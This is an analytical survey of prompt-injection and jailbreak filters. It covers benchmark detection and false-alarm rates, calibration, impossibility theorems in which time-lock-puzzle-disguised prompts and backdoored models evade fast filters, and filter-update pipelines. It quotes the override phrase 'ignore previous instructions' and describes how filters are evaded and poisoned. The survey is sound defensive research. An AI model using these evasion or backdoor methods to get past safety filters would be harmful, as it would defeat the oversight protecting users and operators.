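Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for texts from the benchmarks and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which were complete emails, tables and code answers, with and without injections. They included none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, because BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's developers had used only the training half. But both halves come from the same source and are inserted into the same kinds of document. PIGuard detected 97.9% of the attacks when Liu tested it on both halves together, only slightly more than the 95.1% it detected in the test half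 alone.

The τ-bench test uses 62 attacks from InjecAgent, 53 of which appear in PIGuard's training data as short prompts without any surrounding tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Nine attacks are a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output.

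By contrast, the Horizon-Labs filter's training data includes five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from the three benchmarks in those datasets, yet the filter leads on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detection depends more on whether an input's form resembles that of the training inputs than on whether the training data included the attack itself.

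The evidence for this explanation is strongest for PIGuard. Among the other filters' developers, only Horizon-Labs publishes enough training data to check it. Some results fit the explanation less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, but it catches only a fifth of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet its larger model catches more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, much like direct jailbreaks, which may be why a filter trained on ordinary prompts can recognize them.

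Detection also depends on the purpose of the injection. Some BIPIA injections ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard catches 93% of these, the first Prompt Guard 39%, and none of the other filters or judges more than 20%. Researchers disagree about whether a filter should catch them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left out BIPIA's ordinary task instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, because a filter is arguably right to give them a low score. Liu kept them. For an operator who agrees with Biswas, the low BIPIA scores in the table matter less.

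### False alarms on tool outputs

Liu also counted how often the filters, at their default thresholds, flagged harmless tool outputs. The rates ranged from zero to over 90%. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password, and the tool replies that it has updated the password. PIGuard gives this reply a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

A moderate false-alarm rate can stop most of an agent's work, because an agent reads several outputs per task and any one can trigger a false alarm. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. At 3.5 outputs per task, independent false alarms at that rate would affect about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5), close to the 69.1% Liu counted. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs, which affected 59.8% of tasks.

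False-alarm rates, unlike detection rates, carried over fairly well from one agent benchmark to the other. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.67, which means that roughly five in six pairs of filters were in the same order on both. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both Prompt Guard 2 models flagged less than 1% of the harmless outputs on each benchmark. This makes it more likely that the set-up explains much of the 96% that *Semalith v1.4* reported for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. A team can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms without any attacks, by running a filter on harmless outputs from its own agent.

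Tests on ordinary prose can't replace tests on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs. The formatting of tool outputs causes some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from the AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold stayed about the same. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Changing this label from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

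Changes such as removing field names take almost no effort, but they don't fix an unsuitable filter. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy, synthetic records, and Liu chose where to insert the attacks in τ-bench. Real tool outputs are messier, so the exact rates will differ in practice.

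### Harmless questions about security

Unfamiliar harmless text can also come from users. Someone who asks how prompt injection works, or how to write instructions that resist it, uses many of the same words as an attacker. *PIDS-Bench* includes 1,472 harmless prompts of this kind, 872 selected by topic from public collections of prompts and conversations and 600 written to resemble attacks as closely as possible. Two people judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

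The researchers trained three filters on other data and tested them on the public security-related prompts. The best, a fine-tuned encoder called DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data like its training set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. It flagged 31.4% of the security-related prompts, and the other two filters each flagged about 46%.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried thresholds across the whole range, but none let any filter keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public security-related prompts. The best compromise for DeBERTa-v3 still flagged 22.6% of them, on average over five training runs. In one of these runs, 32.1% of all the security-related prompts scored 0.9 or higher, which puts many false alarms far above any threshold that would still catch most attacks.

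Released filters, at their default settings, had trouble with the same prompts.

| Filter | Security-related harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught, main test |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 94.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, smallest model | 18.0% | 42.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 15.2% | 36.9% |

The two filters with the fewest false alarms also missed more than half of the attacks. Neither was built to catch the whole range of injections in this test, which partly explains their low detection rates.

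To reduce false alarms, the researchers added 419 harmless security questions to the training data, similar in style to the 600 they had written for the test. After retraining, DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A second encoder's rate on the public prompts fell further, from 46.1% to 39.0%, but with only five training runs this could be chance. Varying the number of added questions between 100 and 419 made no clear difference.

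A developer who tested the retrained filter only on prompts similar to the added ones would have thought the problem was solved. Training on questions from real users might work better, but the researchers did not try it. Their training data may also be flawed, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the harmless examples taken from public collections. That alone may have made real users' wording unfamiliar to the filters.

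These prompts are a deliberately hard test, and the rates are a poor guide for a shop's customer-service chatbot, which rarely gets questions about system prompts. The rates are much more relevant to a tool used by programmers or security staff.

### Thresholds and scores on new data

Liu set a separate threshold for each benchmark, but an operator usually chooses one threshold on the available test data and keeps it when the traffic changes. To test the effect of keeping one threshold, Biswas set the thresholds of three released filters so that each flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied the same thresholds to other datasets. A general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as a fourth filter.

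The table shows results for direct attacks from the dataset Biswas used to set the threshold, and for one group of BIPIA injections. These injections try to change how the model answers, for example by making it switch to another language, without introducing harmful content.

| Filter | Direct attacks missed | Injections in documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
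| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller model | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The 1% false-alarm rate did not hold on documents. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40 times as many harmless texts as intended, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged a tenth as many as intended and missed most of the injections.

A new threshold would recover many of the attacks that Qwen2.5-7B missed, because the model still scored most injections higher than most harmless documents (AUC 0.909). No threshold can fix ProtectAI v2's results on the same documents, because it tended to score harmless documents higher than injections (AUC 0.424).

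Biswas also measured the filters' confidence on the attacks they missed. If a filter gives an attack a score of p, its confidence that the text is harmless is 1 − p. This confidence averaged at least 0.99 over the missed attacks on every dataset with enough misses to measure, although the miss rates varied widely.

The thresholds nearly guarantee that the models will be highly confident when they miss an attack. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed must have scored below that, which means the model was at least 0.996 confident that the attack was harmless. The need for such a low threshold is more informative. Nearly all the harmless prompts scored close to zero, and so did more than half of the attacks. A two-threshold design, with a second check only for middling scores, would therefore have let those attacks through.

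Developers can check whether scores are trustworthy by measuring calibration. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts that score around 0.2 are attacks. The usual measure sorts texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of attacks:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of texts in bin b, and N is the total number of texts. A perfect score is 0. When attacks are rare, a low ECE can hide missed attacks because harmless texts dominate the average. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of documents with harmful injections, but only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks. A filter that scored every text as 0 would miss every attack and still have an ECE of 60 ÷ 838, or 0.072.

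Biswas therefore recalculated the error for the attacks alone and got 0.907, which means that the average attack scored only 0.093. He takes this as proof of severe miscalibration, but a filter that gave every text in this set a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.928 on the attacks alone. The attack-only error is more useful as a record of how low attacks score. An operator shouldn't treat a low ECE as evidence that a text with a low score is safe.

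### Guard models on newly written requests

The tests so far mostly concern prompt injection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, most of them built to recognize harmful requests. It compared their performance on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their performance on 145 that Young wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as business or research.

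Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that rarely blocks anything would therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if it recognized new attacks as well as old ones.

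Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately over the whole test. The last column of the table applies those rates to the new set's 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts to estimate the accuracy expected if novelty made no difference.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 83% |
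| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 79% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 78% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

For Llama Guard 3, the mix explains nearly all of the 26-point gap. For Qwen3Guard, it explains only about 8 of 57 points, so the three strongest models do have serious trouble with the new prompts. Young recommends judging guards by the size of the gap and highlights Granite Guardian 3.2, which has the smallest. But over the whole test, this model wrongly blocked a third of the harmless prompts and caught only half of the harmful ones, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

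Young suggests the strongest models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges he can't prove it. The new prompts were also of a harder kind, and he wrote them in styles he expected to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of his examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want their chatbot to answer.

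### Known jailbreaks, and a second check on the answer

Filters do much better against attacks that have circulated for some time. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published jailbreak methods on several main models, using 417 harmful requests. At least one of the filters they tested could detect nearly every method. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated the danger of jailbreaks because they attacked the main model alone, whereas real applications usually have filters around it.

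They also measured how well a filter works when it checks both the prompt and the answer. Checking the answer helps against disguised requests, because an answer that is useful to the attacker often states the harmful content openly. Without a filter, one of the jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the answers, and 13% of the attempts passed both checks.

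If the two checks had failed independently, only 0.33 × 0.19, or about 6%, would have passed both. Prompts that get past the first check therefore tend to produce answers that get past the second. OpenAI's moderation service shows the same pattern on this jailbreak. It flagged 49% of the prompts and 47% of the answers, and 37% of the attempts passed both checks, compared with the 27% expected if the failures were independent.

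No filter was reliable against every attack. OpenAI's service flagged only 3% of the prompts from another jailbreak against Mistral-7B, while the first Prompt Guard and InjecGuard flagged all of them. An operator could run several filters and block whatever any of them flags, but the false alarms would add up too. The first Prompt Guard succeeded partly because it flags text so readily. It caught nearly all the prompts from most of the jailbreaks, but in Liu's tests it also flagged 31.9% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 9.5% of the injections there.

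These results are compatible with the large drops on unfamiliar inputs, because the jailbreaks were already public and Xin and colleagues counted detections without holding the filters to a 1% false-alarm rate. Biswas got similar results on a public set of jailbreak prompts close to what the three filters he tested were built to catch. The filters missed only 14%, 1% and 8% of the attacks, though both Prompt Guard 2 models flagged more than 16% of the harmless prompts in that set.

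## Whether any filter could catch every attack

No filter in these tests caught every attack on every benchmark. The developers may have had too few examples, in which case more data would let the filters catch the rest. Or some attacks may get past any filter that has to let ordinary traffic through, however much data its developers collect.

### What more training data can do

Some theory supports collecting more data. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the computer scientist Greg Gluch, describes a 2020 method by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues in which a classifier may decline to answer. It declines if any two of the rules it considers fit every training example but give different answers for the new input. Otherwise, it gives the answer that all the fitting rules share. If the correct rule is among those it considers, this answer must be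 right, even for an input that an attacker wrote to fool it.

If the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and a request for a password always occur together in the toy filter's training data, "block the phrase" and "block the request" fit that data equally well. The two rules give different answers for an attack that contains the request but not the phrase, so the filter would abstain instead of passing it. It would also abstain on the security newsletter, which quotes the phrase but contains no request. The operator would have to block both texts or send both to a slower check. Adding labelled newsletters to the training set would settle which rule to use, so more data does help here.

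The method is meant to abstain rarely on traffic that resembles the training data, but the procedure in the notes doesn't guarantee this. Suppose all the training texts are harmless, and the possible rules are "block nothing" and, for each possible text, "block only this text". For any text outside the training set, "block nothing" and the rule that blocks only that text both fit the training data but disagree about whether to block it, so the filter would abstain on all new traffic.

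### A theorem about fast filters

For some models, no amount of data would be enough. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their theorem concerns two sources of prompts, one innocent and one harmful. The innocent source must produce varied prompts, as a large group of ordinary users would. The order of the steps matters:

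1. Take any such innocent source and any language model.
2. There exist a harmful source, about as fast as the innocent one, and a modified version of the model.
3. The modified model gives harmful answers to prompts from the harmful source and behaves like the original on nearly all innocent prompts.
4. No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can distinguish the two sources.

The last step covers every fast filter, even one whose developers know exactly how the harmful source works and have trained it on a million of that source's prompts. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) therefore say that better training data can't remove the barrier.

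Cryptographers measure how well a program distinguishes two sources by its advantage. For a filter, this is

advantage = |detection rate − false-alarm rate|

Under the theorem, the advantage is close to zero. If it is at most 0.001, a filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches at most 1.1% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates together, so the AUC stays near 0.5, the value for random scoring.

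### Why the filter's computing budget matters

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard example in 1996. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for

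r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, replacing the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the maker still finishes quickly, but the solver needs billions of squarings. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, although decades of experience in cryptography suggest that none exists. A quantum computer that could factor n would provide a shortcut, and cryptographers have proposed other puzzles that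 may resist such machines.

In the theorem, t is small enough for the main model to solve the puzzle but too large for the filter. A filter with as much time as the model could also solve the puzzle and find what it hides. Operators usually choose much smaller filters to limit cost and delay. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than they expect GPT-5 or Gemini to have. But parameter counts are only a rough guide, because solving a time-lock puzzle depends on how many successive steps a model can perform. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers performs many more successive steps than a filter that outputs a single verdict.

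The theorem also assumes a gap between the filter's steps and the model's that is much wider than a factor of two or ten. If the model takes about t steps, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, t^ε would be a million. The proof doesn't specify ε, so an operator can't use the theorem to calculate how large a filter needs to be.

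### How the proof works

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. They turn the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. The innocent source, like any language model, uses random bits to choose each next word. The harmful source uses the disguised string instead, producing an ordinary-looking prompt about something else.

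The modified model works out which bits led to the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. Ordinary prompts almost never decrypt to a harmful request, so the model answers them normally.

If a fast filter could tell the two sources apart, anyone could use it to tell the disguised puzzle from coin flips without doing the t steps of work, which would contradict the assumption about time-lock puzzles. The proof also depends on innocent prompts being varied enough. If a service offers its users only four questions, all equally popular, each prompt has two bits of randomness, far too few to hold a puzzle.

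### What the theorem leaves open

Ball and colleagues built the modified model for the proof, and ordinary chatbots don't search the wording of prompts for hidden puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't show that any particular model already in use is vulnerable. They describe the adversary as a prompt source and a model working together, whereas Ball and colleagues write that the attack needs no collusion. Both descriptions are fair, because any user could send such a prompt without sharing a secret with the model, but someone must first have built a model that responds to it.

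Ball and colleagues argue that the result matters anyway, because an outside body that imposes a filter on models it can't inspect needs the filter to work for all of them. This is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on filters alone. The argument is weaker for an operator that adds a filter to a model from a developer it trusts. In the 2025 version, they also note that a flaw in Ethereum contracts looked contrived until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

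Their 2026 version adds small experiments in which, in most cases, disguised attacks got past two released filters more often than undisguised ones did. Undoing the disguises took little computation, so the results are better evidence of gaps in the filters' training than of a limit on computing power.

The theorem is that such prompts exist. It doesn't estimate how often they would occur in real traffic or limit how many ordinary jailbreaks a filter can catch. The low detection rates that Liu and others measured can be explained without cryptography.

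Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover stronger filters, but these need the model to hold a secret.

| What attacker and model share | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| A secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| A public key, with the matching private key held by the model | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |

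A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A computation takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, which is the usual standard for feasibility. In the last two cases, even a filter larger than the main model can fail, but only if the main model has what amounts to a deliberate backdoor. If the attacker needs just one harmful prompt, a shared secret key is enough, and the proof needs no unproven assumption.

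All three versions concern filters that cannot access the model's internals. The modified model has to decrypt the harmful request before answering it, so a probe that reads its activations might detect the request then. Checking the answer might also work, as it sometimes does against ordinary jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm no efficient filter can recognize from the text.

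They conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that much weaker filters can fail but not that equally strong ones would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might also be able to fool an equally strong filter.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that for any finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that defeats it. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026). He builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which states, roughly, that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

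Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin from 1974, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can output "ab" a million times, but most texts have no program much shorter than themselves. For a text x and a number n, the statement to prove is:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

The proof has four steps:

1. Any policy against harmful prompts blocks infinitely many texts, because people can always add harmless words to a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text. T is therefore true for infinitely many blocked texts.
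2. Now imagine a program that searches through all blocked texts and all possible proofs. When it finds a valid proof of T for some x, it outputs that x and stops.
3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a billion, that is only 30 bits, so the whole program is much shorter than n.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and T would be false. A checker that accepts only valid proofs can therefore never confirm T for any of these texts.

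Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, whereas a filter has to decide whether a text is forbidden. For example, a simple program can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". The theorem applies here too, since infinitely many texts contain the word and the program can't prove how complex most of them are, but it still blocks them all. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy already blocks the texts in the proof.

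Real models limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev adds a version for a finite number of prompts. This version has a further problem, because any text has a program only slightly longer than itself, one that contains the text and outputs it. T is therefore false for every prompt once n is well above the length of the longest one, and n can't grow as freely as the proof requires. The search program also has to contain the checker, so if the checker is longer than the longest prompt, the contradiction never arises. A limit of a million tokens allows about 4 megabytes of text, while even the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, with 22 million parameters, takes up 22 megabytes at one byte per parameter.

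The proof appears to have drawn little public criticism so far. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported the conclusion without questioning this step. The newsletter writer disesdi went further and called AI "unsecurable through guardrails".

Vassilev's article also contains a simpler and better argument, which is based on ambiguity and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem or cryptography. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. If all three send the same words, a filter that has only the text must block all three or allow all three. More data could at best improve the filter's estimate of how often thieves ask the question. So if intent is what makes a prompt an attack, no filter can catch every attack without also blocking some innocent users.

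### What an imperfect filter costs an attacker

A filter that some prompts can defeat may still make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose that each attempt costs the attacker c and the filter misses a share m of attempts. If the attempts are independent, finding a prompt that works costs c/m on average. If the prompt then works N times before the operator blocks it, and each use is worth v, the attack pays on average only if

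N × v > c / m

If each attempt costs $2 and the filter misses 1% of attacks, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average, or $200, to find a prompt that gets through. If each use of that prompt is worth $50, 20 uses bring in $1,000 and the attacker makes a profit. If the operator blocks the prompt after three uses, it brings in only $150 and the attacker loses money. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the search would cost about $2,000, which even 20 uses wouldn't cover. These figures are invented, and real attackers may need fewer attempts because they learn from their failures.

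In a June 2026 statement from NIST, Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that organisations employ red teams to search constantly for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The first two measures reduce m and N in the formula, and limiting the damage may reduce v. Vassilev also warns that once hackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. A prompt that defeats a widely used filter can therefore have a large N even if each operator responds quickly.

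However, an attacker running out of resources is different from an attack becoming unprofitable. A criminal gang may give up when an attack is no longer profitable, but a government may continue for reasons other than money. Vassilev offers no measurements of what attacks cost before or after an update. In the article itself, he claims only that updating a policy with newly discovered attacks "may be effective".

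## How filters are updated after a new attack appears

A new attack keeps working until the operator releases a filter that can catch it. Before that, someone has to discover the attack, confirm that it is a real gap and not a single odd mistake, collect or write training data, retrain the filter, and test the new version. If the old filter stays in place during all of these steps,

attacks passed = attempts per hour × miss rate × hours exposed

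The hours exposed start at the attack's first use, which may be long before anyone notices it. The formula treats the number of attempts as constant, but that number may well grow as word of a successful attack spreads.

### Sangfor's update system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes SESG, a system that automates most of these steps. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used it since April 2026 to update its commercial filter, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor and the first author was an intern there, so the paper is largely a vendor's account of its own product.

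An update begins when Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, confirms a gap in the filter. The team learns of new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own test attacks, research papers and security forums. It learns of new categories of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that notices the filter letting through requests for help with gambling.

SESG also looks for categories that nobody has reported. It uses an embedding model to turn each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), finds the ten most similar texts in the training set, and calculates a novelty score:

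s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The sum runs over the ten similar texts x′, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. If the ten similarities average 0.7, the novelty score is 0.3. SESG scores every training text against the rest of the training set and uses the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold.

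About 1% of familiar traffic will therefore exceed the threshold too. SESG groups similar high-scoring conversations and sends a group to the blue team only once it contains at least 30 conversations. The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. This minimum keeps the reviewing manageable, but an attack that only a few people use may never reach it.

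### Writing and selecting the training data

For each confirmed threat, the blue team supplies a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually in both Chinese and English.

The harmless half of the examples is meant to prevent new false alarms. For a jailbreak technique, SESG puts both harmless and harmful requests into the new style, so that the filter can't classify them by style alone. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. For instance, a harmless example about gambling might ask how to discourage it. SESG checks the labels against the blue team's description and sends faulty examples back for repair.

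Next, the current filter classifies every example eight times, with some randomness in its output. SESG counts an example as hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones, so that the new version is also trained on what the old one handled well. It adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones for the label that the filter handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

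The published totals imply that the gambling update used about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. There were more harmful ones because the old filter's main fault was letting gambling requests through. Adding a quarter of the first number (380) and half of the second (280) brings the selection to 2,740 examples. Ming and colleagues compared the filter updated on this selection to four alternatives, including the original filter.

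| Training examples for the gambling update | Number | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original filter) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard ones, and easy ones with the two shares swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The test had only 357 attacks and 399 harmless texts, so the advantage over using all 4,000 examples amounts to seven attacks and two false alarms. On role-play jailbreaks, the two methods had almost the same F1. The main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set, which matters because SESG trains every new version from the same base model on the data kept from all previous updates.

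Retraining on all the data is a precaution against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. It also lets Sangfor discard a bad version without affecting the next.

### Rules for release

SESG tests each new version and chooses what to do from its F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG writes new training data.
- If it is at least 95, and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points, SESG releases the version.
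- In all other cases, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, and tests again.

If a threat fails twice, the blue team takes over.

These rules set no separate limit on false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, a filter that catches every attack but also blocks 10% of the harmless texts has an F1 of 95.2, which is high enough for release. The 5-point allowance also applies to each update separately, so small losses could add up over many releases, though they didn't over the first six. For each earlier threat, the final version's F1 was within 0.6 points of the F1 at that threat's own release. On six general safety benchmarks, the largest drop from the original filter was 0.2 points.

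### Update times and attacks that get through

Confirming a threat and preparing the examples takes the blue team about 2 hours. Writing the training data takes another 5 hours, checking and selecting it takes 3, and training takes 6, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail also needed reinforcement learning, which takes about 8 more hours. Doing the same work by hand took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours per threat.

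Suppose attackers send 200 gambling requests an hour to the original filter. It catches 42.58% of them, so about 115 an hour get through. The last column of the table adds a week in which nobody notices the attack.

| Hours from start of confirmation to release | Attacks passed | Attacks passed, including an unnoticed week |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,840 | 21,130 |
| 24 | 2,760 | 22,050 |
| 40 | 4,590 | 23,890 |
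| 90 | 10,340 | 29,630 |

Cutting the update time from 90 hours to 16 prevents about 8,500 successful attack requests, whether or not the attack first goes unnoticed for a week. That is 82% of the total without the unnoticed week, but only 29% with it. Sangfor measures update time from when someone notices the attack. Ming and colleagues add that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review, and the 16 hours don't include that review. An operator that already retrains within a day may therefore gain more from finding attacks sooner.

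### How well the updates worked

From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. SESG failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language, because the language models that generate its training data are weak in such languages. The blue team then took over. Before SESG, the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

The largest published gain was on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, where F1 rose from 21.56 to 98.98. Filters from other companies also did badly on this test, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88 out of 100. But Sangfor's categories of harm follow legal requirements where it operates, and developers elsewhere may not have meant their filters to block such claims.

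Sangfor's own test sets also exaggerate the gains, because the company built them largely from cases that its filter had got wrong. Ming and colleagues therefore added three sets of attacks from published research on jailbreaks. These sets contain no harmless texts, so precision is always 1 and the detection rate can be calculated from the F1 score as F1 ÷ (2 − F1). Over the six updates, detection rose from 60% to 89% on classical-Chinese rewriting, from 70% to 94% on role-play, and from 56% to 86% on attacks in symbolic logic. The gains are still large, but between 6% and 14% of the attacks in each set get through after the sixth update.

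SESG needs human confirmation before it starts an update, which can add up to 2 hours. Ming and colleagues kept this step because of the risk of poisoning. If a filter learns automatically from its own traffic, people can deliberately send it misleading texts to teach it to block harmless requests or accept an attack.

### Learning from unusual prompts

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a filter with 137 million parameters that starts its own updates, learning from any prompt that lies far enough from its training data. They had worked with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model.

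It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the data normally varies. For a single feature,

distance = |value − average| ÷ standard deviation

If a feature averages 10 in the training data with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt with a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away. With many features, the formula also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together. AdaptiveGuard calculates a new prompt's distance from the average harmless training prompt and from the average harmful one, and flags the prompt as unusual if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

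Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten known types and 954 ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The researchers had trained the filter to recognize unusual text using 17,176 prompts from a public jailbreak collection, so some of the ten types may not have been entirely new to it.

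The filter then learned from the flagged jailbreaks one at a time. For a typical jailbreak type, it needed two prompts to reach its best detection rate on other prompts of that type, though the hardest type took 38. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the filter's F1 on ordinary prompts. It ended at 80% when they retrained the entire filter, but stayed at about 85% with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones.

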